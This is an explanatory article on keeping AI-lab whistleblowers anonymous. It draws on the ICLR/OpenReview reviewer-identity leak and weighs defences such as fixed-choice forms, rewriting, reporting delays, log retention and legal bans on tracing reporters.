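ICLR learned of the fault on the morning of 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. By then somebody had copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the conference's total, and the data soon circulated online. The next morning, the organisers found that one person had posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. By 1 December ICLR had got every public copy that it knew of taken down, but private copies may still exist.

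According to ICLR, the fault had existed since authors and reviewers began discussing the papers, about three weeks before the mass copying. People had offered reviewers bribes and threatened or harassed them, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. Many of those responsible came from outside the ICLR community.

ICLR stopped the discussions, gave every paper a new area chair and restored all the reviews and scores to what they had been before the discussions. This undid any changes that reviewers had made under pressure, but also legitimate ones, such as a higher score for an author who had answered a criticism well. The new area chairs had to read the discussions and estimate how they would have ended, and ICLR gave them extra time to do so.

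The organisers later found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to previous years, which suggested to them that the response had worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it can't show whether a particular paper got the right decision.

ICLR could repair its decisions after the leak, but it couldn't make the reviewers anonymous again. If a lab's reporting channel leaked, the lab could likewise reopen an investigation or replace an investigator, but a manager who had learned who complained would still know.

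Preventing such leaks takes money. ICML, another large AI conference, doubled its donation to OpenReview to help it hire staff, buy more thorough security audits and reward people who report faults. Anyone setting up a channel for AI staff should budget for the same things from the start, since a list of people who have reported their employers would attract at least as much interest as a list of reviewers.

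Good security won't protect reporters if a court orders whoever holds their names to hand them over. AIWI says OpenAI has subpoenaed nonprofit critics. A nonprofit that receives reports from lab staff should assume it could face a similar demand, though the subpoenas don't show that OpenAI obtained any source's identity. The surest protection is to delete the names, as NASA's aviation scheme does, or never collect them, but then the recipient can't phone the reporter later.

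### What do the defences cost?

No single defence covers every kind of clue, and most make a report less detailed or slower to take effect.

| Defence | What it hides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-choice form | Writing style and incidental details | The form can't describe an unexpected problem |
| Rewriting by somebody else | Writing style | Lost nuance, and another person or machine sees the report |
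| Broader job description | The speaker's exact role | Less credibility |
| Delay | When the speaker learned the facts | Less time to prevent harm |
| No visitor logs | Devices and networks | Less evidence after a break-in |
| Ban on identifying reporters | Nothing, but it discourages searches | Harder investigations of real security breaches |

A style test has almost nothing to analyse in a fixed-choice form, but the answers can still identify someone. Six questions with four options each allow 4,096 combinations, more than one for each person at a lab with 4,000 staff. If the questions cover the reporter's team, the model and the week of the incident, one combination may fit only one person. The form should therefore include only the questions the recipient needs answered to decide what to do next. Like the broad incident categories described earlier, a fixed-choice form suits familiar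 problems better than new ones.

Rewriting preserves more detail. A lawyer, journalist or language model can rewrite the report in plain prose, and the reporter can check that the meaning hasn't changed. Lermen and colleagues cite research in which language models anonymised text while keeping it useful, and other research in which revealing details remained. They also mention a study in which even the best models struggled to identify the people in anonymised court decisions. Careful editing can therefore work, but changing the wording doesn't help if only three people knew the reported fact.

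An OpenAI employee who used ChatGPT to rewrite a complaint about OpenAI would be giving the text to the company. Using a model that runs on a personal device avoids this. Employees also shouldn't ask a model to imitate a particular colleague, because the employer might then blame that colleague.

A broader job description helps hide the author only if the report's content is equally vague. In the example above, describing the author as one of 200 safety researchers, instead of one of 25 people with access, would reduce the chance that a flagged person is the author from 79% to 31%, but readers would have less reason to believe the report.

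Waiting to report can make the reporter harder to identify, because more people learn the information. Suppose six people know about a failed test on Monday and 60 know by Friday. Someone flagged by the same style test would have a 95% chance of being the author on Monday, but a 60% chance on Friday. The report would have to leave out anything that only the first six knew. The delay may not matter for a complaint about a lab's culture, but it could matter a great deal if the lab plans to release the model on Thursday. The reporter could warn a regulator in confidence on Monday and ask it not to publish or mention the report until more people know. The regulator might still have to choose between protecting the reporter and intervening before the release.

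Deleting all logs would make some leaks harder to investigate. After the OpenReview fault, server logs helped its managers conclude that the effect on ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviews for language-technology conferences, was very minor (ARR, 2025). Without the logs, the organisers might have had to treat many more reviews as suspect. A reporting channel could record which staff members opened a report but not the network addresses that reporters used. It would have to keep the staff records long enough to investigate a leak. If a fault lasted three weeks, as OpenReview's did, deleting logs after seven days would leave the first two weeks unexplained.

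As defences, Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk copying of users' posts and that AI providers watch for attempts to identify people with their models, though they doubt that providers could prevent such misuse. Neither measure would do much to protect lab staff, because their employer already has their messages and can run its own models.

A ban on trying to identify reporters would apply directly to the employer. AI conferences have similar rules for peer review. After the OpenReview leak, ACL, the main professional association for language technology, warned that using or sharing the leaked names could lead to rejected papers and multi-year bans. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* also called doing so a serious violation of the conference's rules. These threats matter to researchers who need to publish, but the conferences have little power over outsiders, who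 were behind many of the cases that ICLR investigated.

A law could ban employers from trying to identify whistleblowers, but a lab could say it found the whistleblower by accident while looking for a thief. Labs have to investigate stolen model weights and leaked security details, so a complete ban on tracing leaks would be unreasonable. SB 53 contains no explicit ban, even a partial one.

A narrower rule could forbid labs from searching for whoever sent a report to a protected channel, and require someone independent of management to approve any other leak search that might expose that person. The search tool would also have to log every query for a regulator to inspect. The regulator could then see whether anyone had pasted in the text of an anonymous safety report, which would be much easier to prove than a manager's motive for moving an engineer to another team.
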